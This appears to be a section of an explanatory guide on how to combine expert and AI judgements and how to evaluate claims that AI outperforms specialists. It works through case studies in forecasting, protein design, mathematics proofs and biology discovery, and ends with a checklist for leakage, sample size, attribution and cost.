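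The averaging formula suggests that novices should usually defer to a good AI. If a novice's typical error is 2, the AI's is 0.8 and ρ is 0.3, the best weight for the novice's own estimate is only 4%. A plain average would have an error variance of 1.4, more than twice the AI's. A novice may contribute more by giving the AI complete information, which many participants in Bean and colleagues' study failed to do.

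### Choosing an arrangement

| Arrangement | Conditions that favour it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | The expert has a better record on this task, or has information the AI can't get, such as how a patient's abdomen feels | Inconsistency, and omissions the AI would have caught |
| AI alone | The AI has a clearly better record, people who overrule it are usually wrong, and mistakes are cheap or easy to reverse | Nobody notices when conditions change and the AI gets worse |
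| Independent judgements, then averaged | The answer is a number or a probability, and the two are similarly accurate but make different mistakes | Both rely on the same faulty information |
| AI as critic | The answer is a plan, a diagnosis or a text, and the expert can check each objection | The AI echoes the expert, or talks the expert out of a right answer |

If the expert has no scored record, the next best guide to the first row is whether the work has regular patterns and gives prompt feedback, the conditions for trusting intuition.

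The best evidence for using AI as a critic comes from the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial who answered before seeing the AI's analysis. When they revised their answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on those decisions. The review of 52 clinical studies also found larger gains when clinicians saw the AI's output together with the case instead of after making up their minds. Seeing it early probably makes people follow it more, which helps only if the AI diagnoses better than they do.

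An organisation that doesn't know which row applies can have its experts and the AI answer the same cases separately for a few months. For yes-or-no questions, it can find out which is more accurate by checking only the cases where they disagree, because when they agree, they are either both right or both wrong.

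## Checking a claim that AI beats specialists

Few people can run a trial like that, so most people who read that an AI has beaten doctors, forecasters or mathematicians have to judge the claim from someone else's trial. They can find most of the weak claims by asking six questions.

### 1. Who were the humans?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI on chemistry and biology, lists what developers should disclose about a human baseline, meaning the human scores they compare with the AI's. They should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the conditions, including any resources people could use, and how the test differed from the AI's. Developers who didn't test people should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers'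 reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

These details can change the result. In Microsoft's diagnosis test, letting doctors look things up raised their score by 14 points. Pay can matter too, since people paid a fixed fee per case have a reason to hurry.

When AI is compared with specialists, one side can have far more resources than the other. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed working binders (small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen molecule) for 14 of 15 targets and beat human experts on some. Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing, which Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says is more than the vast majority of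 protein designers have. The result is good evidence of what Claude can do with that budget, but weaker evidence that it is more skilled than a designer with a small one.

First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published, is unusually open about how much human effort the problems took. For the second set of problems, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) asked contributors to describe the difficulty before any AI was tested. One problem had taken its authors a few hours, while another had taken two mathematicians four to five months. "AI solved a research problem" can therefore describe very different achievements.

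### 2. Could the answers have leaked?

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. On 177 Metaculus questions that had already closed, the bot had a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Testing on past questions, or backtesting, is quick because the outcomes are already known. But the bot could search the web, which by then contained the answers.

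Developers usually try to prevent this by accepting only pages dated before the forecast. These dates aren't reliable, because a search engine can get them wrong, and an editor may have added the verdict to an article first published before the trial. Even unaltered pages can hint at the outcome. For example, a search engine may rank old articles about an obscure candidate highly only because the candidate later won.

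The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose somebody asked in 2022 whether a volcano would erupt before 2030. A 2024 test that uses only resolved questions can include this one only if the volcano has already erupted. A bot that answers Yes to every such question will get them all right without any forecasting skill.

FiveThirtyNine's lead also depended on adjusting the bot's forecasts but not the crowd's. Its original Brier score was 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd's. The developers then used Platt scaling to correct the bot's caution. Such a correction is legitimate if developers settle it in advance, using other questions. But a crowd can be too cautious as well, so this comparison can't show that the bot's forecasts were better informed. When the researcher Danny Halawi informally tried the bot on different questions, the result did not hold up.

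Pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Claude had access to the human entries for four of the six design contests in the protein study. Anthropic had told Claude not to use existing binders as a starting point, but that is weaker protection than Claude not having the entries, so the other two contests are better evidence.

The safest questions are those whose answers aren't available anywhere yet. Metaculus uses future events and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. First Proof told its contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no data. This protection ends when the answers come out. The developers of a system called Ansatz tested it on First Proof's second set, whose solutions have been public since June. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*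 (2026) reports that they switched off web search, a sensible precaution that still can't remove anything a model has already learned in training.

### 3. How many attempts were there?

*The copier line* compared 527 forecasters with prediction markets. Suppose none of them was better than the market, and each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. On average, 527 × 0.05, or about 26, would pass. If the tests were independent, the number would usually be between 16 and 36. Forecasters who answer the same questions tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so in practice the number could vary much more. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each forecaster needs a p-value below about 0.0001.

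Readers can make this correction only if they know how many tests there were. A company that tries 20 versions of its system and publishes only the best result has the same problem as the leaderboard, but outsiders don't see the other 19 results.

Estimating how likely an AI is to solve a new problem also requires counting its failures. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and presented 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model was given. This is a remarkable rate for problems that mathematicians had left open, but someone with a new open problem of the same kind should expect roughly a one in 17 chance of a full solution.

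A report may also leave out failed attempts at a single problem. A model that finds a proof on 10% of its attempts has about a 65% chance of finding at least one if it tries ten times, but someone then has to recognise which attempt is right. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the project's first set of problems, OpenAI says that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. OpenAI at first thought six of its proofs were probably correct, then decided that one of them was wrong. It disclosed all this and said the process was not as clean as a controlled test. Credit for those results therefore belongs to both the model and the experts who selected the attempts.

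### 4. Is the sample large enough?

A published margin of error is enough to work out how many questions a contest would have needed. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the bots finished 1.25 points behind the Pros on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average. With 99 questions, that distance is 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is 1.83. Multiplying by √99 gives the typical spread of the score on a single question:

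1.83 × √99 ≈ 18.2 points.

The spread is about 15 times the gap, so the gap is hard to see. Suppose the Pros really are 1.25 points better. To have an 80% chance of confirming this at the usual 5% level, a contest needs

((1.96 + 0.84) × 18.2 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,660 questions.

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must be from zero to pass the test. The 0.84 raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80%. Collecting 1,660 questions at 99 a season would take almost 17 seasons, and both sides would have changed long before then.

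A gap twice as large takes a quarter as many questions to detect. With 99 questions and this spread, Metaculus had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about five points. For the second quarter of 2025, the same calculation gives a much larger spread, about 42 points, but the bots were 20 points behind. The contest had 93 questions, and about 34 would have been enough to detect a gap that size.

These calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. Ten questions about one election may all depend on the same surprise, in which case they provide little more evidence than one question.

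Small samples are common in tests that need experts to mark the answers. If an AI solves nine of ten problems, its true success rate on problems of that kind could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. For seven out of ten, the range is 35% to 93%. These ranges overlap so much that ten problems are too few to show which of two systems with these scores is better.

### 5. Who did the work?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system with repeated stretches of DNA like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours "with only high-level direction from our scientists", according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

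Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist whose team at the University of Copenhagen had been studying the system, disputed this account. Mestre had worked on it for four years and often used Claude in the research, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre called Claude's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the team had shared with the model. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested.

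Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the two groups may have found the same pattern independently. Claude would then not have been first, but the result would still be good evidence of its ability, since the agents would have found in a day a pattern that a specialist had thought worth years of study.

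Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic had said that the system's function was unknown, and pointed out that CRISPR also began with somebody noticing an unusual repeat. Both sides make fair points. Claude found a lead, and human scientists run the laboratory experiments that could show whether it is important.

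To judge how much Claude did alone, outsiders would need the instructions people gave the agents, the reasons for searching those data, and a list of everything else the agents flagged. If the agents produced hundreds of leads and a biologist picked this one, the biologist did an important part of the work. In its announcement, Anthropic says its method has agents collaborate with people at every step, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery by Claude alone.

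An AI's solution may also rely on earlier human work. In First Proof's second set, three AI systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. One entry followed parts of the paper line by line, down to its labels, without citing it. The solutions do show skill, because Schwartz designed the problem to require an AI to recognise that the paper was relevant and translate its proof. But the systems did not have to find the original argument, which had taken Schwartz about four years, on and off.

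### 6. What did it cost, and who is reporting it?

Reported costs often leave out failed attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each of OpenAI's 372 results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total cost per result is nearly 11 times as high, or about $1,100 to $11,000. That may still be cheap for solving an open problem.

Performance also depends on how much the tester spends. In First Proof's third set, in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold that calls Astra and other models many times, solved nine for $1,888, according to First Proof (2026). Astra cost about $5 per solved problem and ProofCouncil about $210, with the two extra solutions costing over $900 each. These figures exclude the time of the 30 experts who met for two days to check the proofs, and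 anyone who wanted to rely on the proofs would have to pay for that checking too.

The interests of whoever reports a result matter most when nobody else can check it. Tao complains that much of the public evidence on AI and mathematics is biased because developers announce successes but not failures. Outside checks reduce this bias but don't always remove it. Two independent laboratories tested Claude's protein binders, which is good evidence that the binders work, but Anthropic still chose which experiments to publish and how to describe the human competition.

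### First Proof as a well-designed test

First Proof became more rigorous after its first set of problems. In February 2026 the organisers published ten problems, gave everyone a week to solve them and then released the solutions. They did not grade the entries, and they could not verify how much help the AI systems had received. For the second set, they ran every system themselves.

Each system got all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without human help. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent each proof to two or three specialists in its field. These referees had to treat a fault as minor if an expert could be trusted to correct it without further review, and a proof with only minor faults passed.

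Four systems took part, and seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one. On a problem about random processes, one system found a method that differed from the authors' and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry that had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work. Referees often found that the AI proofs explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest ones, so a proof's length and polish were a poor guide to whether it was correct.

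The third set, which allowed human solutions of up to 12 pages instead of eight, added a penalty for wrong answers to discourage bluffing. If a wrong proof loses as much as a right one gains, a system should submit a proof only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than their predecessors had in June, and at least one of the five systems solved each problem correctly. Only four of Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers scored below zero for writing quality.

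First Proof's organisers depend partly on the companies they test. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given unrestricted donations and had entries in the third set. To limit the risk, First Proof does not use company donations to pay its editors, and it publishes the problems, proofs, referee reports, costs and logs so that outsiders can check its decisions.

The test has two larger limits. *First Proof* (2026) acknowledges that it covers only the last stage of research, after somebody has chosen the question and stated it precisely. Also, no mathematicians tried the same ten problems in 24 hours, so the results show what AI systems can prove, but not whether they beat mathematicians.

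### Claims that experts beat AI

The same questions apply when the experts are said to have won. In June 2026 Nature reported that the AI models in First Proof's second set had not lived up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. The AI scored seven out of ten, while people scored ten because the organisers accepted only problems that the contributors had already solved, sometimes after months of work. A mathematician who had one day to solve all ten, in ten different fields, would probably solve very few. OpenAI suggested a fairer comparison when it said that a university department with the right specialists might solve many of the first set's problems in a week.

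The organisers had also tried the problems on several AI models beforehand, and those models had failed all ten in the final set. This could have made AI look worse than it was, but the effect was probably small because only two problems dropped out at that stage. If both had stayed in and counted as AI successes, the result would have been nine out of 12, or 75%.

Technical faults can also count against an AI. In the second set, ProofCouncil produced no answer to one problem because of a fault, and the Princeton team said that errors had corrupted parts of its system's run. Such failures matter to users, but they are weak evidence of the underlying model's mathematical ability.

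The most common weakness in these claims is an outdated model. Four months after *Nature*'s report, the best system solved nine of ten new problems. Metaculus's bots went from clearly behind the Pros to almost level in about a year. Medical studies can take longer than that to be published, so the relevant date is the model's release rather than the paper's publication.

Testers can also choose a weak system or use a good one badly. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), one of the five entries used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, and every proof that entry submitted contained major errors. A researcher who had tested only that system would have concluded that AI can't do research mathematics, even though ProofCouncil solved nine of the problems that same week. A claim that AI can't do something should be based on tests of the best available systems, with the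 tools and time that a serious user would give them.

### A checklist

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar set of checks for AI mathematics. Several of these researchers helped build one of First Proof's entries. The paper adds a check on whether the AI solved the intended problem or an easier one that resembles it, and this is worth checking first in any field.

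If the answers leaked or the specialists had no fair chance, the score is almost useless as a comparison. If the sample is small, the claim may still be true, but it needs another test. High costs or human help usually mean the claim is true of something narrower than the headline.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Was it the right task? | The test resembles the work the reader needs done | A tidy exam stands in for a whole job |
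| Who were the humans? | Specialists in the field, with normal time, tools and pay | "Experts" with no details, or no human contestants |
| Could the answers have leaked? | Future events or unpublished problems | Past questions with web search, or a correction applied to one side |
| How many attempts were there? | The report counts every system, attempt and failure | A list of successes, or the best of an unknown number |
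| Is the sample large enough? | The margin of error is much smaller than the lead | A small lead on a few dozen questions, or no margin given |
| Who did the work? | Full logs show what people contributed | "Autonomous", but people chose the problem, the hints or the best answer |
| What did it cost? | The total includes failed attempts and expert checking | A price for successes only |
| Who is reporting it? | Outsiders ran the test or can repeat it | The seller chose, ran and marked the test |
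| If the experts won, was the AI at its best? | A current model with suitable tools | An old or weak model, or problems chosen because AI had failed them |
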